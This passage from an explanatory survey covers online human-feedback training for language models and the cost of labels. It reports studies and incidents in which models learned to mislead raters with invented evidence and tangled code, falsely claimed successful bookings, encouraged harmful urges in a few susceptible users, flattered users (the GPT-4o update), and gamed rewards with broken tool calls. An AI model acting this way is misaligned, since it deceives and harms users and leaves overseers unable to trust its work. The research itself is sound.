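The same project provided an early argument for collecting labels online. When agents learned Pong from labels gathered only at the start of training, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up endless volleys. When labels were collected throughout training, agents did nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's real score. Raters can penalize an endless volley because they can see that no one scores. In the grasping task, they saw nothing wrong, so more labels from the same camera would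 have rewarded the trick again. OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines that helped raters judge depth.

### People's approval and correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on language-model raters directly. They used two tasks with known answers:

- **Reading comprehension:** the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.
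- **Programming:** the policy wrote a Python program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it, and could run it on tests of their own.

For reading comprehension, they trained policies of 7 billion parameters against two reward models, one based on people's judgments of such arguments and one on general chat preferences. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study found that raters mostly wrote a few simple tests. The raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training:

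| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The trained reading policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming policy wrote tangled programs that passed every test the raters tried. In one example, its program passed 26.8 percent of the full test suite, while the earlier policy's program passed 58.3 percent. Raters easily found the flaw in the earlier program. They spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so lack of effort does not explain the result. When Wen and colleagues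 trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the policy misled raters far less often.

The study shows that a policy can learn to exploit a stand-in for raters and then fool real people in the same way. The rewards stayed fixed during training, so the study does not test repeated collection. But it is reasonable to infer that fresh labels would reinforce this behavior, because the raters approved more of the wrong answers.

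#### The dispute over the reading task

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training setup made correct answers hard to learn. It cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models also never saw the story, so the policy could learn to make its answers sound right but not to get them right.

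They reran the version with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full story and switching to Llama 3.1 with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they used the new model but left the text missing, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the story. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. They also found a milder form of the problem in programming, where about a third of the prompts were cut short.

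In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that such truncation is common in popular training software. They also say that they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check long texts. That is a reasonable way to model hurried raters, but the result then shows only what happens when the reward can't track the truth and the policy can't find it. Chandna and colleagues' result suggests that when a policy has access to the right answer, giving it is often an easier way to earn approval than misleading raters. They do not dispute the general incentive to mislead, and say that it has already appeared in production systems trained on users' feedback.

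#### A more recent model

Newer evidence from human participants is more about what people approve of than about the effects of training. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), about 400 people discussed policy questions or revised emails with GPT-5.4-mini. Each person used one of four versions, which differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user pushed back on benchmark questions, the version told to put accuracy first stayed truthful on 81.9 percent of them, compared with 59.6 percent for the standard version and 8.7 percent for the most agreeable one. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and rated the most agreeable version about the same as the standard one.

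Training on satisfaction ratings like these would do little to discourage the fall in accuracy from 59.6 to 8.7 percent. Naveed and Fain changed only the instructions, so their study does not show that training would produce that fall. The accuracy figures come from separate factual tests, so participants did not necessarily overlook errors and may instead have disliked the accurate version's manner.

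### Whether deliberate exploration makes this worse

An optimism bonus sends unfamiliar responses to raters whether or not the raters can judge them. Suppose raters would overrate response C, but the reward model currently scores it 0. At β = 0.05, passive exploration almost never produces C, so the mistake does no harm and the policy's average true reward is 0.49. With a bonus, raters see C and prefer it, and training on their preferences lowers the average true reward to 0.01.

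If C is excellent, discovering it raises the true reward from 0.49 to 0.99. In this example, exploration is worthwhile only if at least about half of the unfamiliar responses that raters love deserve their high ratings. That share could be lower for long technical answers, or for text unlike anything raters have seen, where their usual shortcuts may fail. It could also be higher, because people may read strange text more carefully.

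All of this is inference, because the experiments on XPO, DEPO and information-directed exploration did not compare accurate raters with systematically mistaken ones. Exploration might also help developers by exposing an exploit while it is still rare enough to fix, but only if someone recognizes it as an exploit.

### Helping raters judge better

Raters can sharply reduce exploitation without catching every bad response. Suppose they notice the flaw in C a quarter of the time and otherwise judge it as before. At β = 0.05, C's share of the policy's answers falls from 97 to about 17 percent. If they notice it half the time, C's share falls below 0.2 percent. But real flaws vary. If the flaws in some versions of C are harder to notice, those versions earn higher scores, and training favors them.

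#### Assistance, debate and time

Wen and colleagues list several ways AI could help raters, including written critiques, automatically generated tests, and debates in which models argue for opposing answers. They did not measure the effects of these aids, and they note that researchers have seldom tested such aids on subtle, misleading errors. The critic that helped Kenton and colleagues' AI judge might help people less, since people can tire of long criticisms or find them persuasive for the wrong reasons.

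The evidence for giving raters more time is also indirect. The correct answers in the reading task come from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit, so people can evidently answer these questions given enough time. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or compare raters of different skill. Their task-specific reward model was trained on judgments made without time pressure, yet training against it still produced misleading arguments. More careful labels are of limited use if the reward model doesn't have access to the evidence behind them.

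#### Ratings after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes when people give their ratings. In the main experiment, a shopping assistant is given the features of three products and advises a customer who can't see them. The customer's utility is −1 for a product that lacks the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid.

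When ratings came right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. One assistant told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Satisfaction and utility both rose when ratings came after a simulation of what the customer bought and how it turned out, and utility ended above zero. The assistant trained on these later ratings truthfully said that none of the televisions had 8K.

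In training, a language model with 70 billion parameters played the customer and rater and simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues report that people in an online study also made better choices and were more satisfied with the assistant trained on later ratings. The method works because the simulated outcome does not depend on the assistant's claims, so exaggerating no longer improves the rating. It suits advice with a clear and fairly quick result. The real outcome of a medical or career decision might take years, and the accuracy of a simulated one depends on the model that predicts it.

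#### Correcting for known mistakes

Developers can also keep the labels unchanged and correct for the raters' mistakes when learning from them. Lang and colleagues did this in their installation examples by giving the learning algorithm information about what the rater could see and believed. The algorithm then found the best policy in three of four cases where standard training had failed, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. In the remaining case, hiding errors during a successful installation left no trace in the log, so the algorithm could not learn from the labels how bad hiding them was. To use this method with real raters, developers would first have to find out what each person believes.

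Shapira and colleagues derive a narrower correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising is β · log(m_agree/m_correct), or zero if that is negative. They have not tested this correction in training. It also requires a program that reliably detects agreement, and a policy trained against such a detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

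## When the model learns to influence the people who rate it

The policies in the previous section gained approval by triggering mistakes that raters already made. Repeated rounds also let a policy earn better ratings by changing what raters approve of or by getting its approval from the people who are easiest to please.

Suppose raters at first give response C a reward of 0, below A's 0.5. After weeks of using a model that often answers C, they have come to like C and give it a reward of 1. Better information about C would not reverse this, because the raters' standard has changed and they haven't overlooked anything.

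Ratings can also shift when nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users prefer C to A and the other 900 prefer A. The model answers C, and after each round half of the remaining users who prefer A leave. After four rounds only 56 of the 900 remain, so 64 percent of the remaining users prefer C, and new labels favor it.

Regret guarantees compare a policy with the best policy under one fixed reward. If the reward depends on the policy, "best" has more than one meaning. Always answering A is best by the raters' original standard and always answering C falls 0.5 short, while the reverse is true by their later standard. Collecting more labels can't determine which standard to use, because each batch accurately records what raters wanted at the time.

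### Rewards that the model can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal framework for this problem. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a system in state s takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state. They add the person's cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as s:

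T(s_next, θ_next | s, θ, a).

They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

In their main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob values being shown the content at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he values it at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, these are the totals over ten steps:

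| Standard | Always show the content | Never show it |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's preferences at each step | +800 | 0 |
| Bob's preferences at the end | +1,000 | 0 |

It seems reasonable to respect what Bob wanted before the system changed him, and also to care how he feels at each moment, but the two standards lead to opposite policies. Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems trained on engagement to the second row. They compare ordinary RLHF to the third because raters judge a response after it has affected them.

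Sticking to the original preferences also has problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his preferences, the best policy by that standard keeps him one and pulls him back if he drifts away. Retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob would repeat that he wants the content. New preference labels can therefore confirm an earlier influence instead of correcting it. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, but he then dislikes the life, which the example represents as a penalty of 10 per step.

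Training a system to consider only the next response removes some of the incentive to influence raters. Judged by Bob's preferences at each step, showing the content totals −100 after one step and 0 after two, so the total becomes positive only from the third step. But a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which a system that plans further ahead would avoid, because clickbait raises engagement now and reduces trust later.

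Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. Some reward undesirable influence, and others are so cautious that they permit almost nothing. Their own most cautious proposal accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have, which in Bob's case leaves only inaction.

The mathematics can't distinguish good influence from bad, so someone has to decide which changes are legitimate. The numbers in the conspiracy-content example would also fit piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, and many parents would defend those lessons. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows every reward function and how it changes. Their examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often real systems would fail.

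### Targeting a few susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, over repeated rounds of feedback from simulated users. In each round, language models playing the users gave the current policy's conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the policy on these ratings with KTO, a relative of DPO that needs individually rated responses instead of pairs.

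| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for urges such as drug use or violence | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip with a failing tool | Any reply that didn't mention the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a first harmful act, such as smoking | A conversation after which they did it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that more users did it |
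| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Only the advice setting involves changing the person to get a better rating, and Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic. In the booking setting, the policy exploits what users can't see, and in the other two it exploits a taste they already have.

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the method explored only by random sampling. Williams and colleagues expect better exploration to make manipulation more effective, but did not test this.

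In another experiment, most of the therapy users rewarded sound advice, while background text implied that the rest were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these susceptible users made up only 2 percent of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while advising everyone else appropriately. It could also identify them from other clues when the text didn't describe them as gullible.

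The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective helps explain why such a small share is enough. It sets the best response to each prompt from that prompt's own rewards, however rare the prompt is. Suppose sound advice earns 0.5 from everyone, while encouragement earns 1 from the susceptible 2 percent and 0 from the rest. Encouraging everyone earns an average of 0.02, and giving everyone sound advice earns 0.50. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest sound advice earns 0.51, a difference that a developer watching the average would barely notice.

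Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about them. Williams and colleagues point out that this protection weakens when raters hold their own conversations with the model, as they did in Bai and colleagues' project.

#### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried adding standard safety data to every round. Even when it made up 75 percent of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy conversations. The added data did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which could reassure developers who relied on them.

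They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was consistently best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from claiming false success. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by commenting on the weather at the destination, and the filter was worse at recognizing this.

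Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, even when every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the therapy model scored the same as the original model. These tests don't contain the cues that trigger the behavior, so developers would have to inspect conversations like those in the training data to detect it.

Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behavior. The main weakness of this evidence is that the feedback was simulated, since nobody has measured what share of real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use. Wen and colleagues' human study supports the finding that models learn to mislead raters, but not the finding that they single out some raters.

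### Evidence that conversations change people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or did not. On a seven-point scale, people who used the affirming chatbot considered themselves about 1 point more in the right than the others did, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

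The same behavior shifted people's judgment and earned better ratings, so training on such ratings could reinforce influence. But nobody trained a model on these ratings, and the experiment covered a single conversation. It also had no group without a chatbot, so the other chatbot's pushback may explain some of the gap.

A truthful model also influences people. In Naveed and Fain's study, participants changed their stated opinion in about 37 percent of discussions, and the version told to put accuracy first moved them toward less agreement with the statement under discussion than the standard version did. Developers can't avoid all influence on raters, so they need a way to judge which kinds to accept.

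Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, classifying each by whether it could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

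Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them. A thumbs-up given before the regret would still count as approval in training. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes scored the riskier response higher.

The share of risky conversations in the feedback data rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Users may have come to trust AI more, or different users may have started leaving feedback, which would be selection among raters.

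### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared within days, attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on May 2 with more detail. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

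One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

Outside observers suggested another cause. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* links to commentators who collected examples and noted a change in the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. OpenAI did not name this as a cause in either of its accounts, although it did edit the system prompt as a stopgap.

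Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which compares versions on randomly chosen users, seemed to like it. No release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response, a decision it later called wrong.

By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioral problems block a release even when metrics looked good. It also planned to add an optional early-testing phase, give more weight to expert testers' impressions and long-term satisfaction, and give users more control over the model's personality.

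The episode shows that a popular product can pass a user trial because of the behavior that makes it worse. It is weaker evidence that the model changed its raters, because OpenAI's explanation requires only that users already liked agreement, and neither account includes a measurement of whether users' standards shifted.

### Products that train on live feedback

Despite this risk, companies have good reasons to learn from users. Live feedback needs no paid raters, and it covers the requests people actually make, so it can reach prompts that a fixed data set misses. Published accounts describe several such systems:

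| Product | Signal | Time between updates | Measured change | Exploits or over-optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Heart reactions | Not reported | Up to 28% more heart reactions | Unneeded goodbyes |
| Meta's character chat | Mainly annotators' rankings, with some user signals | About a month | Up to 19.4% more depth of engagement | One over-optimized version |
| Cursor Tab | Whether programmers accept a suggestion | 1.5 to 2 hours | 28% higher acceptance rate | None reported |
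| Cursor Composer | Programmers' responses to the model's work | As little as five hours | 2.28% rise in edits kept | Broken tool calls, avoided edits |

#### Meta's assistants

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which responses would get a heart from users of the Meta AI chatbot. They combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They ran one cycle of training followed by a user trial, so the results show how the signal behaves but not what would happen over many rounds.

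With a weight of 0.1 on the new reward, hearts rose by 9.7 percent and the helpfulness score fell by 4 percent. With a weight of 0.3, hearts rose by 28 percent and helpfulness fell by 16 percent. Only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart, so a 28 percent increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

The model learned to end conversations, which is when users often leave a heart. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a model may also have the most influence over what a person wants.

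In the CharacterFlywheel paper, Nie and colleagues explain that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. Users also often skip the thumbs-up for a clarifying question and reward the concrete answer that follows. Meta's character-chat team therefore used predicted user reactions only to help select training examples and did not train on them directly.

Over-optimization still occurred. The reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7 percent of the time, while the one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7 percent of the time. In the user trial, depth of engagement fell by 2.9 percent. The team now aims to keep such win rates below 65 percent and treats a wide gap between the two reward models as a warning.

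In the same project, training on prompts from conversations with the latest model gave 10.6 percent more depth of engagement than training the same starting model on prompts from conversations with earlier versions.

#### Cursor's coding models

Cursor, a code editor, updates its models much faster. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the model learns when not to make a suggestion. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, which is better than showing nothing only when p is above 25 percent. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, but programmers accepted a larger share of them, so they accepted about as many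 as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, trains on billions of tokens of user interactions in each cycle. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent in an A/B test. They also describe two exploits. The developers discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize code it hadn't written.

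Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are less likely to succeed in live training, because real users want their work done and will not tolerate a model that only appears to help. This is plausible for code, where a programmer soon finds out whether an edit works. Even so, the developers caught the clarifying-question exploit through their own monitoring. The argument is weaker for flattery, because users who enjoy it have less reason to object.

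#### When users adapt during a test

An A/B test can also mislead because users change what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) gives the example of a person who asks a model to reschedule a meeting, gets an excellent email, and then trusts it with a more sensitive message. Suppose the better model satisfies users on 90 percent of easy requests and 70 percent of hard ones, while the worse model satisfies them on 85 and 60 percent. If half of the better model's requests become hard, but only a tenth of the worse model's do, their overall scores are 80 and 82.5 percent. The worse model scores higher overall despite being worse at both kinds of request. Giving both models the same requests would rank them correctly on those requests, but it would not show how each model changes what its users ask for.

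## What fresh human labels cost and how they are collected

Developers who rely on trained raters instead of live users have to pay for each comparison and wait for it.

### The steps of a labeling round

1. The developers choose prompts, or ask the raters to write them.
2. One or more recent policies write two responses to each prompt.
3. The developers give the raters instructions and examples, and often a qualifying test.
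4. The raters compare the responses, and reviewers check the labels and discard unreliable ones.
5. The developers retrain the reward model and then the policy.
6. They test the new policy. If it is better, it writes responses for the next round.

Much of the delay comes from checking and testing. At least two people reviewed every annotation in *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public data set from NVIDIA. Nie and colleagues spent seven days testing each candidate model for Meta's character chat on users.

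Developers lose time if they pause training while the raters work. If they continue, the policy may no longer give the responses the labels describe by the time the labels arrive. These stale labels may still be correct, but they provide little information about the current policy's mistakes. In the three-response example, one update at β = 0.05 raised C from 0.1 to 97 percent of answers. Labels still being collected on the old policy's responses would almost all compare A with B.

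Nie and colleagues measured a related drop in their reward models' accuracy. A model trained on labels up to September 23, 2024 predicted 72.5 percent of the choices in its latest batch of recorded conversations, but only 57.2 percent in the batch of October 18. On live conversations, its accuracy fell from 60.8 to 50.3 percent, about the same as guessing. Adding the October labels raised accuracy on that month's recorded conversations to 72.1 percent.

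The September model did no worse on December's recorded conversations than on October's. If a steadily changing policy were the only cause of the initial drop in accuracy, accuracy should have kept falling. Some of that drop may therefore come from features specific to each batch, such as its prompts.

### How Meta collected labels for Llama

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023) in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, as more raters joined and experienced ones worked faster. For each comparison, a rater wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and marked how much better the chosen one was.

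Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF. Before each new round of tuning, it gathered comparisons of the latest model's responses to keep the reward model accurate on them.

As the model improved, raters marked many more pairs as nearly equal, which made later labels harder to learn from. On Meta's helpfulness test, the reward model correctly predicted 80.7 percent of choices when one response was significantly better, but only 54.7 percent when the difference was negligible. A late comparison can therefore cost as much as an early one but provide less information.

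*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with new preference labels. Raters compared two responses from different models, some of which specialized in skills such as coding. They could also edit the better response, and the edited version ranked above both. The developers made the prompts harder as the model improved, and discarded pairs in which raters judged one response only slightly or marginally better.

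They trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far, but mainly used the latest batches for DPO. This fits the experiments described earlier, in which pooling old labels helped reward models, while DPO learned most from responses the current policy was likely to produce.

Nie and colleagues' 2026 paper shows that repeated collection of human labels continued in at least one large product. Their raters judged recorded conversations or chatted with the model themselves. The team changed the guidelines as little as possible so it could combine old and new labels.

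### Recipes without repeated human rounds

Other recent recipes use models to produce most or all of the preference signal. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on 1.25 million prompts, each with a generated reference answer. Human raters did not help build this training set, but people ranked responses for a separate evaluation. The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 recipes described earlier also get their preference pairs from models.

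In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people verified fewer than 500,000 preference pairs, and an automatic process then curated tens of millions more. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial data barely improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily.

It is hard to tell how many leading developers still run rounds of human labeling. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis finding that reports on major models almost stopped describing raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of such reports, found no figure for the amount of human preference data used for Google's Gemini models. But *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data that year.

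### Prices and times

Published prices for human labels cover different tasks and are calculated differently. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) applies Google Cloud's price for classifying text to the length of a summarization example. *HRLAIF* (2024) counts three raters for each pair. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) takes its human price from a 2021 estimate. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) divides the labor cost of a 2022 crowdwork project by the number of examples it produced.

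| Source | Year | Human label | AI label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | 2023 | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 to 1 |
| *HRLAIF*, per prompt with nine responses | 2024 | About ¥150 | ¥0.32 | About 470 to 1 |
| Lambert | 2025 | $1 to more than $10 | Less than $0.01 | More than 100 to 1 |
| *Balancing the Budget* | 2025 | $0.50 to $1 | $0.001 to $0.01 | 50 to 1,000 to 1 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 2025 | $0.10 to $0.70 | Not given | Not given |
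| Banerjee and colleagues | 2026 | $1.30 | $0.010 to $0.019 | 67 to 127 to 1 |

The price Banerjee and colleagues give for AI labels also covers writing the conversation and both responses. For helpfulness data, the judge accounted for about 98.5 percent of that price because it produced 32 votes on each pair.

The price of a human label depends heavily on how much the annotator has to read. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people classified TikTok comments for 8.3 cents each. Preference comparisons for Skywork-Reward-V2 took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Comparisons in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), which used deliberately difficult prompts and long responses, averaged 419 seconds, or about 7 minutes. Questions in one part of *MM-RLHF* (2025), which covers images as well as text, took more than 8 minutes on average.

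Long comparisons are expensive when experts do them. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a vendor set hourly rates of $28 to $90, depending on a rater's education and country. At those rates, a 419-second comparison would cost about $3.30 to $10.50.

### Selecting raters and checking their work

For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement below 75 percent counted against an applicant without automatically ruling them out. This makes sense if raters are meant to apply the researchers' standard. The raters in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* were told to follow their own opinions, so disagreement between them was not necessarily an error.

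Wang and colleagues recruited more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, programming questions to people with software experience, and questions in other languages to fluent speakers. Raters had to explain each choice briefly. They could search the internet but not use language models. Three to five people judged each pair, so the 40,476 pairs required at least 121,000 judgments.

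Their raters' agreement was 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But they calculated this after keeping only the three most similar judgments for each pair and removing pairs with large disagreements. Unfiltered agreement can be much lower. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, two of the researchers each labeled the same 50 comparisons per task and agreed on 80 percent for helpfulness and 60 percent for summarization.

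Ties also raise the price of each usable label. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), 26 percent of judgments are ties in MultiPref, a data set with two expert and two crowd labels for each pair. If developers discard those ties, a price of $1.30 per label becomes $1.76 per usable label.

Collecting several labels per pair may be unnecessary for training. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair, then trained one reward model on the unanimous pairs and another on a single random label for every pair. On unanimous test pairs, the models were right 70.9 and 71.0 percent of the time, respectively. On test pairs with single labels, they barely beat an untrained baseline, because label noise hid most of their improvement. Single labels may therefore be best for training and repeated labels for testing, although Nie and colleagues caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

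Working conditions can also affect labels. Paying raters per comparison gives them a reason to hurry, which matters most for long answers with subtle errors. Llama 2's developers found that labels from different vendors led to noticeably different models. Wang and colleagues found that one vendor's raters gave strong judgments more often than another's, perhaps because of how the raters were trained, although the two groups also worked on different prompts.

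Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. The inconsistency was biased in one direction.

### A budget for 20,000 comparisons

Suppose developers can afford 20,000 comparisons at $1.30 each. They can collect them in one round of 20,000, four rounds of 5,000 or twenty rounds of 1,000. The other assumptions are:

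- The raters complete 2,500 comparisons a week, the middle of the range for the Skywork team of fewer than 20 people.
- Preparing prompts, checking labels, retraining and testing take one more week per round, during which the raters stop.
- Three raters judge 200 test comparisons in each round, which costs $780.
- Each round retrains the model from its starting point on all the labels so far.

*Balancing the Budget* reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples, updating only a small set of added weights, took about an hour on a $1.75-per-hour processor. Training on preference pairs would cost several times as much but still be cheap for a model of this size. The table also includes a model that costs 1,000 times as much to train.

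| | One round | Four rounds | Twenty rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | $26,000 | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Human testing | $780 | $3,120 | $15,600 |
| Retraining the small model | $4 | $9 | $37 |
| Retraining the expensive model | $3,500 | $8,750 | $36,750 |
| Total, small model | $26,784 | $29,129 | $41,637 |
| Total, expensive model | $30,280 | $37,870 | $78,350 |
| Calendar time | 9 weeks | 12 weeks | 28 weeks |

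For the small model, the extra cost of running four rounds instead of one would buy about 1,800 more labels in a single round, an increase of 9 percent. Four rounds are therefore worth the money if fresher responses help more than those extra labels would. Twenty rounds would have to help more than a 57 percent increase in labels. In the four-round simulation described earlier, most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, so four rounds are much easier to justify than twenty. The batches need not be equal in size, since the theory of on-policy DPO supports larger ones at the start and end.

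Hiring five times as many raters would shorten the one-round plan from 9 weeks to 2.6, but the twenty-round plan only from 28 weeks to 21.6, because most of the longer plan's time goes to checking, retraining and testing. Anthropic had to do these steps quickly to make its roughly weekly updates in 2022.

Developers could instead keep the raters working during these steps. The twenty-round plan would then also take 9 weeks, but the raters would complete two and a half batches during each one-week wait, so the policy writing the responses would never have been trained on the two or three most recent batches of feedback.

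Asghari and colleagues also found that shorter rounds improve results, but that retraining from scratch each time then takes too much compute. Their online method instead makes small updates after every 64 labels. A team completing 2,500 comparisons in a 40-hour week would collect that many about once an hour. Their simulated rater answered immediately and needed no review, but human labels would have to enter training before anyone had time to check them thoroughly.

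### When cheaper labels save more than better-chosen ones

These are the costs of labeling 20,000 pairs with general raters at $1.30 or experts at $10, if an AI label costs one cent:

| Method | Human labels | Cost with general raters | Cost with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People label every pair | 20,000 | $26,000 | $200,000 |
| People label a well-chosen tenth | 2,000 | $2,600 | $20,000 |
| AI labels every pair and people correct 6 percent | 1,200 | $1,760 | $12,200 |
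| AI labels every pair | 0 | $200 | $200 |

The second row assumes the tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues achieved with their full online method and a simulated rater. The third uses the share of human labels that Xu and colleagues needed on a fixed set of conversations, where corrections raised the resulting reward model's accuracy from 74.7 to 89.6 percent.

Choosing carefully which comparisons to label saves the most money when each label is expensive. Cutting 20,000 comparisons to 2,000 saves $180,000 with experts but only $180 with the AI judge, which might not cover the cost of the selection method. It also cuts the example team's labeling time from eight weeks to less than one week.

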